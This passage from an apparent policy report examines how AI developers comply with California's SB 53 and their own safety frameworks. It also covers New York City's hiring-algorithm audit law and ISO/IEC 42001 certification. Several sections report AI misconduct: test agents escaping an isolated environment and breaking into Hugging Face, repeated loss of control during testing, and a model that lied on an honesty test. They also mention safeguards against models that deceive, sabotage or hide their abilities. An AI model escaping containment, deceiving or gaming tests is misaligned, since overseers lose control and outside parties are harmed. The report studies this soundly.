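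Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation and nuclear power built their practices over decades. They graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and could not see whether the company kept it. A company could therefore raise its grade considerably by writing a better document without changing its practices.

### Reading a framework for what it permits

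In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) studied the April 2025 version of OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, using a method from research on how objects shape behaviour. A speed bump discourages fast driving, for instance, while a locked gate refuses entry. Similarly, a clause in a policy can allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action, but only a demand or a refusal leaves the reader no choice.

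The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a panel of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards for new models. Under one clause, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he names, "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". This allows the chief executive to release a model that the group has not reviewed. The clause's stated purpose, to stop the group from blocking a decision by delay, is sensible. A board committee oversees decisions made without the group, but Coggins and colleagues class this oversight as a request for accountability, not a demand.

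They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of three kinds of danger (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) but does not demand evaluation of any. They also compared it with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT and found that the framework prioritised only three.

Some of this criticism is too harsh. The 24 categories include, for example, unequal performance across groups, which one would not expect a policy on mass casualties to cover. The researchers also treat the framework as unable to demand anything because it is only a PDF file, but the same is true of nearly every corporate policy. They base their claim that OpenAI *encourages* the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities on its removal of the "medium" label from the framework. "Allows" would be more accurate, since removing a label does not encourage anyone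 to release a model.

Their method is still useful for understanding SB 53. A law that obliges a company to follow its framework can turn a request in that framework into something closer to a demand, but it cannot do this for a clause that only gives permission. If the framework lets the chief executive bypass the advisory group, he complies with it whether or not he consults the group.

### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

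According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework that SB 53 requires must explain how the company assesses its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects its systems and governs itself internally. The company must follow the framework and review it every year.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, a large developer's report on each new model must disclose the results of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, any part outside evaluators played, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The developer can meet this requirement with a system card, the technical and safety report that developers already publish with a model, if the card contains this information. Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security, so a short report does not necessarily mean the developer did little work.

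Legislators narrowed the ban on materially false or misleading statements before passing the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists an exemption for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It also records a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Earlier proposals also included outside audits, according to the law firm Steptoe, but the final law does not include them.

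It remains unclear what counts as one violation. If a company promises a test and skips it for three models, a court might find three violations or a single continuing one. This uncertainty, which Stelling and colleagues noted before the law took effect, makes the penalty for breaking a promise hard to estimate.

### The safety of vague wording

Suppose that Alder, the more careful of the two imaginary developers introduced earlier, writes in its framework that it will test every new model for four named dangers and publish each result before release. Birch writes that it will assess relevant risks "as appropriate". Each company then tests a new model for two dangers and releases it. Alder could owe up to $2 million for skipping two promised tests, while Birch, which did the same work, probably owes nothing because it can argue that two tests were appropriate. Alder's lawyers therefore have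 a good reason to recommend Birch's wording for next year.

The fines alone give a company little reason to avoid precise promises. Suppose a company makes 20 such promises, with a 5% chance of breaking each in a year and a 50% chance that the state proves a breach and wins the full $1 million. Its expected fines are 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $500,000 a year, which is trivial for a frontier developer. But a precise promise also gives journalists, rivals and plaintiffs something to check, and a company can avoid both the fines and the scrutiny by not making the promise.

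SB 53 limits vagueness somewhat, because a company that omits a required subject has not complied. Companies also benefit financially from a reputation for safety, which is hard to build with phrases like "as appropriate". Vague wording can also be honest, because developers do not yet know which tests best predict a catastrophe, and a company that committed to a poor test would have to keep running it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that the law's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength because the technology changes so quickly.

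Tyler Johnston, who founded a non-profit called the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that companies can choose any rules they like and the law only requires them to follow through. His organisation has accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own rules.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The dispute began with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that this rating should have triggered special safeguards against a model going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Midas said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

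OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the Preparedness Framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It set out this interpretation in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model had gone through the full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy.

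In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, Gallagher writes that OpenAI announced "activating associated safeguards" in the report's introduction but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the framework was not ambiguous.

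Midas has shown that OpenAI gave the model a High rating and then released it without safeguards that a natural reading of the framework seems to require, but not that this is the only reasonable reading. OpenAI weakened its position by publishing its interpretation together with the model, when it already knew which interpretation it needed. Gallagher adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI could not be sure that the model fell outside the rule even on its own reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Whether they would treat safety frameworks the same way is unsettled, but doing so would make vague wording less attractive.

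The second round of allegations concerns a newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European code of practice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI undertook in this document to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each with its own safeguards.

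OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards for these models contain no tiers and no sections that match the four dangers. In September, Midas alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". It had published evaluations of these models under the Preparedness Framework, including its finding that Astra had reached the highest level for cybersecurity, "Critical".

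OpenAI's answer is fair for cyberattacks. A reader who knows that Astra is at the Critical level would learn little more from a tier number, so leaving it out looks like a formal lapse. The answer is much weaker for loss of control, which Midas says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. Coggins and colleagues found much the same in the 2025 version, where OpenAI planned research on models that go rogue but no systematic evaluation. The omission also matters legally, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as summarised by Latham & Watkins, includes a model evading control.

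If OpenAI assessed these models for loss of control under its new framework, SB 53 required it to disclose the results in its model reports. If it did not carry out the assessment, it failed to follow the framework. OpenAI could rebut this argument by showing that other tests in the system cards amounted to the promised assessment, or that the framework's wording leaves it more room than Midas believes, but its general statement of confidence does not show either.

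Midas's case about the missing tiers is therefore stronger than its case about GPT-5.3-Codex, since anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier. But the missing tiers do not prove that OpenAI's staff neglected the work. They may have studied loss of control under another name, or assigned tiers without publishing them. From outside, the episode resembles decoupling, with one document for the engineers and another for the regulators. OpenAI's internal records would show whether decoupling occurred.

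### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken OpenAI to court, though apparently not over the missing tiers. His case arose from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

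He sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws on its first page, but not SB 53. The case may therefore never settle what a developer is obliged to do under its own framework.

SB 53 may simply have been a poor fit for the break-in at Hugging Face. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists the critical safety incidents that developers must report. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in is not known to have hurt anyone. A model's use of deception against its developer's controls can also count, but only if it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

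Much of the complaint still concerns the gap between OpenAI's statements and its conduct. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed their safeguards and missed signs that agents had already escaped. He says that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks.

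OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta disputes the last point, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

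If Bonta is right, there was a serious gap between OpenAI's policy on testing safeguards and its practice. Alternatively, OpenAI may have had real safeguards that its models defeated, which would be closer to honest failure. The most useful evidence would show what the company knew before July. If it had already seen agents escape and kept testing in the same environment, it would find it hard to claim that it had merely been surprised.

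The possible penalties also differ from those in SB 53, under which a single fine can reach $1 million. Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so one defendant would need 400 violations to reach that amount. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and asks the court to order changes in how the company operates. Either could cost far more than $1 million.

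Four organisations, among them the consumer group Public Citizen, brought a broader case in the same month. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the business formerly known as xAI. The main evidence is what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers of AI, such as the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent further harm and no reliable way to control their systems.

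This claim would not depend on anybody breaking a framework. The plaintiffs' argument implies that a developer could follow its framework fully and still endanger the public, which is a means–ends gap. The claim is also harder to prove than a missing tier. A company's warning about danger shows that it knew of the risk, but is weak evidence of how good its safeguards are. If a court penalised a company for such a warning, developers might become less willing to disclose their concerns.

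### Breaking a promise and changing one

Other developers have also departed from their frameworks, though not always in the same way. A developer can act against the framework in force at the time, or it can replace the framework first and then act. SB 53 punishes only the first of these. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission.

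The clearest apparent breach is xAI's. Gallagher reports that in its August 2025 framework, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. That exception might be reasonable, but a company should write such exceptions into its framework beforehand. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in models that carry out tasks on their own. California could not have fined xAI for the release because SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

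A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. The limit may have led xAI's engineers to make the model more honest, or they may have tuned it until it passed the test. An outside tester could not tell which from the score alone and would need questions that the company had not seen.

Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told Midas that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed Deep Think was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released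 Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Midas suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

That is an inference from timing, and Google may have done all the testing it needed to. But the jump in the score looks like a material increase in performance, whichever model the update was based on. Google could have removed the doubt by publishing the additional evaluations when it launched the update.

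Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to put certain safeguards in place or pause whenever a model reached a certain capability. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 and openly dropped the core commitment to pause. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

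Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which was that the old version had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a very costly slowdown. He does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

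Karnofsky's account suggests how a strict promise can produce nominal compliance. If an honest test result could halt the business, the people who run and interpret the test have a strong incentive to find nothing. Removing the promise to pause may therefore make assessments more candid, but it also means the company would do much less in response to a bad result. Whether the public is safer depends on which effect is larger, and Anthropic's published risk reports will be only partial evidence because the company writes them.

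Gallagher also criticises the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published shortly before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. On her account, Anthropic was legally bound only by the vague document, because the detailed policy was voluntary. If she is right, Anthropic followed the incentive that SB 53 creates, even though it had endorsed the bill. OpenAI also keeps two documents, but it seems to have made the opposite mistake and promised its regulators something that it did not deliver, or at least did not publish.

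None of this shows that Anthropic broke its framework. It gave up a commitment publicly and explained why, so customers, employees and legislators can respond. A critic could reply that the company had promised at Seoul to maintain its framework as well as follow it, and that a promise it can withdraw as soon as it becomes inconvenient was never worth much. This is a good argument for putting minimum standards into law, but it isn't enough to support an enforcement action against Anthropic.

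### Checking what companies publish

Each of these disputes began when outsiders compared public documents. They could see that a tier was missing or that a score exceeded a limit, but not what staff had done inside the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, addresses this problem. According to the report, SB 53 trusts developers to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies are then supposed to verify the developers' claims.

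They consider verification the less developed half. They say California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate AI models, and should make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state still has to make, which is probably their most important point for nominal compliance. Even a skilled official can't verify a promise to act "as appropriate", so the state would have to ask for more precise promises before better checking could help much.

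One of the report's contributors has since moved to the California office that receives developers' risk summaries, another to Anthropic, and Ball, who was an adviser, to OpenAI. This range of experience is useful, but readers may want to consider the moves to Anthropic and OpenAI when they weigh the recommendation to build on the present law.

The European Union relies less on what companies choose to publish. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses or gives a misleading answer. Bonta's complaint about redacted replies suggests that a power to request information is much less effective without a penalty for inadequate answers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the European code as well as for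 SB 53, so the Commission could ask it which risk tiers it assigned to Astra, when it assigned them and who made the decision.

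## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission a bias audit every year and publish the results. The law is more precise than California's SB 53 because the city prescribes the test, including the calculations, and an employer cannot weaken it by promising less. But an employer can avoid the test by deciding that the law does not cover its software, without having to tell anyone.

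The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023 after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. By late 2026 it had been in force for more than three years, compared with less than one for SB 53.

### Which tools the law covers and what employers must do

The law applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, if the software uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking. It covers hiring and promotion for jobs linked to an office in the city. It does not cover pay, dismissal or software that looks for people who have not yet applied, as Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains.

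The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law would therefore apply to an employer that gives a CV-scoring program 40% of the weight in its decisions and experience and education 30% each, but not to one that uses the same program and gives its score 30% and experience 40%. Applicants cannot see these weights, and employers may never have written them down.

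An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, though the employer hires the auditor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool, and must notify candidates in the job advertisement or by post or email. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or an advertisement.

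### The impact ratio

Under the final rule from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who go through to the next stage. The auditor then compares each group with the one that did best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The table applies the formula to 400 invented applicants.

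| Group | Applicants | Put through | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |

Men and women each have a selection rate of 50% overall, and so do Black and white applicants. The ratio is therefore 1.00 for sex alone and for race alone. The disparity appears only in the combined groups, which the audit must also report.

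Under the four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.67, change nothing and still comply with it, although Mondaq's *NYC Releases Automated Employment Decision Tools FAQs Addressing Certain Lingering Questions* notes that other discrimination laws still apply.

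Even a correct ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good workers, and software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1. The ratio also does not cover age or disability. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, and an accurate Local Law 144 audit could have missed that bias.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on a few people are unreliable. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this exclusion removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

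The data may not describe the employer's own applicants well, since the rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that auditors may exclude particular periods if they disclose this, and that they largely decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An employer can therefore comply faithfully, and at some expense, without making its hiring any fairer, which would be a means–ends gap.

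### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues wanted to know whether a job seeker could find the documents the law requires. They listed employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, and added the country's top 100 internship providers and employers identified in a pilot study. After removing companies with no presence near New York, they drew 391 at random from the remaining 511.

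In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that took part in the study, then emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, and found two more audits.

The final count was 18 audits (about 5% of the sample) and 13 notices (about 3%). Only 11 employers had published both. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The true number of notices is therefore probably higher.

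The 5% figure for audits may be too high for employers of this kind, because the researchers deliberately listed the employers that had published the 14 audits found in the pilot study. If all 14 stayed on the list of 511, a random draw of 391 would have picked about 11 of them.

An audit can be missing for many reasons, only some of which are violations, so 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use a hiring algorithm, or may have decided that the law does not cover its software. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it prefers not to publish, or one on a page that nobody found. An outsider looking at the website cannot tell which reason applies.

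Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The term describes how little outsiders can find out about what an organisation has done, while nominal compliance describes the conduct itself.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law, so the share of covered employers that complied can't be calculated. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used covered tools, but 9% if 200 did. The 18 may also include audits from employers that didn't need to publish one. One employer prefaced its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

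### Narrow coverage as an explanation

Employers can reasonably reply to the study that few of them posted audits because the law covers few of them. The law's definition of a covered tool is narrow, and many recruitment programs only schedule interviews or find candidates. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used covered tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. An employer that stops using its tool, or gives its score less weight, complies without publishing anything.

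This could explain much of the gap, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The researchers sent 387 emails, but only about 7% of the employers they contacted completed the survey, and nobody checked the answers. Some employers also seem to have misread the law. Several posted statements that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool whose output counts for more than any other criterion.

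There is also some evidence of concealment. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below that level. One employer took its audit down before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to the researchers, and may have stopped using the tool in New York.

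An employer with a poor audit result has a reason to hide it, because publication would give regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers evidence for a discrimination case. Withholding the audit risks at most $547,500 a year in penalties for a single violation, and only if the city finds out. The threat of federal enforcement may have weakened since the study. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in 2025, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026), though the discrimination statutes still apply to automated decisions.

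These employers do the opposite of Birch, the imaginary developer that files paperwork without doing the work. They pay for an audit but don't publish it. A count of published audits would not distinguish them from employers that never tested anything.

The law's coverage may be narrow and employers may also be concealing audits, but the study cannot show how much each contributes. That uncertainty is a serious flaw in the law. If coverage is narrow, the council should probably extend it, and if employers are hiding audits, the city needs better enforcement. The city cannot tell which it needs as long as employers decide privately whether the law covers them.

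Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any system that reduces data on job seekers to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also want employers to file audits in a common format in one public collection. Illinois has drafted similarly broad rules, which would require notice whenever an employer uses AI to influence or facilitate an employment decision, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The drawback of a broader test is that it would also cover employers that barely look at the score.

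### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consultancy that offers audits under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

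The department relied mainly on complaints and received extremely few. Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study in 2024. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's public information line, with complaints of their own. Most of the calls never reached the department, and most were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

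The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found very little wrong (only one problem, according to AI Audits USA, an anonymous website). The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has established that any of the 17 broke the law, and several may involve the same company. Still, the Comptroller's review was in effect a back-check on the department, and the difference is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain. The department could have asked the city's technology office for expert help but had seldom done so.

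The choice of companies matters even more than the number of violations. The department checked 32 companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed because they had published audits. It would have learned nothing about employers that had published no audit, however carefully it checked these 32.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better records, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and closer reviews using interviews and software demonstrations.

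It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not fully investigate the 17 potential violations, though it may look at some of them. The shortage of resources is a fair point for a city agency with many other laws to enforce. But its statement about widespread non-compliance is poorly supported, because it has not looked for violations among employers that publish nothing.

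Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to start investigations on its own. Timko and Schmidt report that the law does allow such investigations but that the department rarely starts them. Their account is probably more accurate, since it follows the Comptroller's review and the department did examine 32 companies.

### Complaints about a tool that applicants cannot see

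Better telephone routing would help only the few applicants who are in a position to complain. A rejected applicant rarely learns whether a person or a program made the decision, let alone how much weight the employer gave a score. The Cornell students had training and knew what they were looking for, yet they often found nothing after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. An applicant who finds no notice cannot know whether the employer has broken the law or has no tool to disclose.

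Few complaints also mean little deterrence. Suppose an audit costs $10,000 and an employer that skips it has a 1% chance of getting caught. Even if the city then imposed the full $547,500, the expected fine would be $5,475, so skipping the audit would be cheaper. Doubling the fine would raise the expected fine to $10,950, slightly more than the audit costs. Raising the chance of getting caught to 10%, at the original fine, would raise it to $54,750.

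Complaints work better where people can see the harm. In September 2026 the department announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over its alleged failure to pay workers in full and on time. Delivery workers can compare their pay with the trips they made. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the settlement also provides for a system for workers to send trip details directly to the department. Job applicants have no comparable record of what an employer's software did with their applications.

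### Enforcement in 2026

The department has become much more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The city plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450. In September it announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, so a lack of technical expertise should be less of an excuse. But WilmerHale's review, published in late November 2026, describes the duties under Local Law 144 in their original terms and mentions no case brought under the law.

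On 1 October the department and two other city agencies stated that a company cannot escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. The statement does not change which hiring tools the audit law covers. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes Mayor Zohran Mamdani's proposal for a law that would let individuals sue over a wide range of unlawful business practices. Even if that law extended to hiring tools, applicants would have to discover that an employer had used one before they could sue.

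The department's work on sick leave is a more promising model. National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the department wrote to more than 56,000 employers and announced that it would compare their payroll records with outside data. A federal health study found that 46% to 63% of employees with access to paid sick leave use it. If an employer's figure is much lower, and there is other evidence that staff had trouble taking leave, the department will charge the employer with denying leave. A low figure could have an innocent cause, such as a young and healthy workforce, but inspectors can use it to decide whom to investigate without waiting for a complaint.

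The department cannot yet do the same for hiring software, because it has no reliable figure for how many employers use it. A new city law, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders research into how such tools affect employees. This would help if it included a count of the employers that use them. The city could also require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses software to score or rank applicants, and to give reasons for any exemption it claims. Some employers would answer falsely, but the department could estimate how many by examining a random sample of the declarations.

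## Management-system certificates, from ISO 14001 to ISO/IEC 42001

A management-system certificate confirms that an outside auditor found certain procedures in an organisation and evidence that staff follow them. It does not confirm that the organisation's products are safe. A company can earn the certificate without the auditor testing any of its software, whereas an auditor under New York's Local Law 144 calculates a result for a particular hiring tool.

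The best-known management-system standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 14001, its environmental standard, requires a factory to work out how it affects the environment, set its own objectives, make people responsible for them, measure progress and correct failures. It sets no limit on pollution, so two factories that make the same product can both hold the certificate even if one pollutes far more than the other. Ferron Vilchez (2016) noted that more than 320,000 organisations had certified under ISO 14001 since its launch in 1996.

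ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Anda Bologa, who writes for the think tank CEPA, says companies must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. She points out that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Google writes on its Google Cloud certification page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A developer therefore chooses most of its own safeguards, much as it chooses its own promises under California's SB 53.

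### From the standard to the certificate

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and a company needs a working management system before it can apply, as the certification body DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* explains. Preparation takes six to twelve months, according to the website Explore Agentic (2026). One of the main documents is a statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it has adopted from the standard's annex and explains why it left out the others.

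The company then hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mainly read documents to check that the company has defined which parts of its business the system covers, has assessed its risks and is ready for a full examination. In stage 2 they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe.

Birch, the imaginary developer whose safety team exists mostly on paper, could probably pass stage 1. Its lawyer would write a risk policy, name the eight people on the team and file the quarterly summaries as evidence of risk assessment. Birch would be more likely to fail stage 2, where an auditor might ask one of the seven product engineers to show the last test she ran and what changed because of it. Her answer would reveal how little safety work the team does. But an auditor who only asked whether the quarterly meeting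 took place would accept a calendar entry as evidence and miss the problem.

When auditors find that a company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system works at all, and the company must correct it before it can be certified. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is normally enough. People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

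A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year. According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), a guide on a personal website, surveillance audits under the AI standard always revisit the clauses on evaluating performance and correcting faults, and look especially at AI systems the company has added since stage 2. An AI incident or a change of scope can lead to an extra audit. These rules matter because a company may replace its main model several times before the certificate expires.

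Accreditation bodies supervise certification bodies, checking whether each is competent to audit against a particular standard, partly by watching its auditors at work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management systems. In January 2026, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI). According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, it is also accredited by the Dutch body, RvA.

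Each check relies on the one below it. The accreditation body mostly examines how auditors work, the auditors mostly examine how the company manages itself, and the company examines its AI. If the company's own tests are poor, the auditors and the accreditation body can do their jobs properly and still miss the danger, which is another instance of the means–ends gap. The standard requires the company to evaluate whether its management system is working, which should help, but the company chooses the measures.

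### The AI developers that hold it

Bologa lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. She adds that large companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold them for parts of their AI operations. A certificate covers only the activities named in its scope, so two developers with the same certificate may have had very different activities audited.

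Google's certification covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. IBM's covers its Granite models, according to Explore Agentic. That site's April 2026 list of ten public holders omits Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not a reliable register. Anthropic's covers "its AI management system", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs*. Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an AI management system, so a customer cannot learn from that description which models or teams the auditors looked at.

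The scope of Google's certificate is a list of products that customers use. Many of the severe risks that safety frameworks address arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it in-house, and the list does not show whether the auditors looked at that work. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI and the test environment from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The auditors had no reason to examine that environment if OpenAI's certificate covers ChatGPT but not internal testing, but if it does cover internal testing, a customer could fairly ask what they concluded about it.

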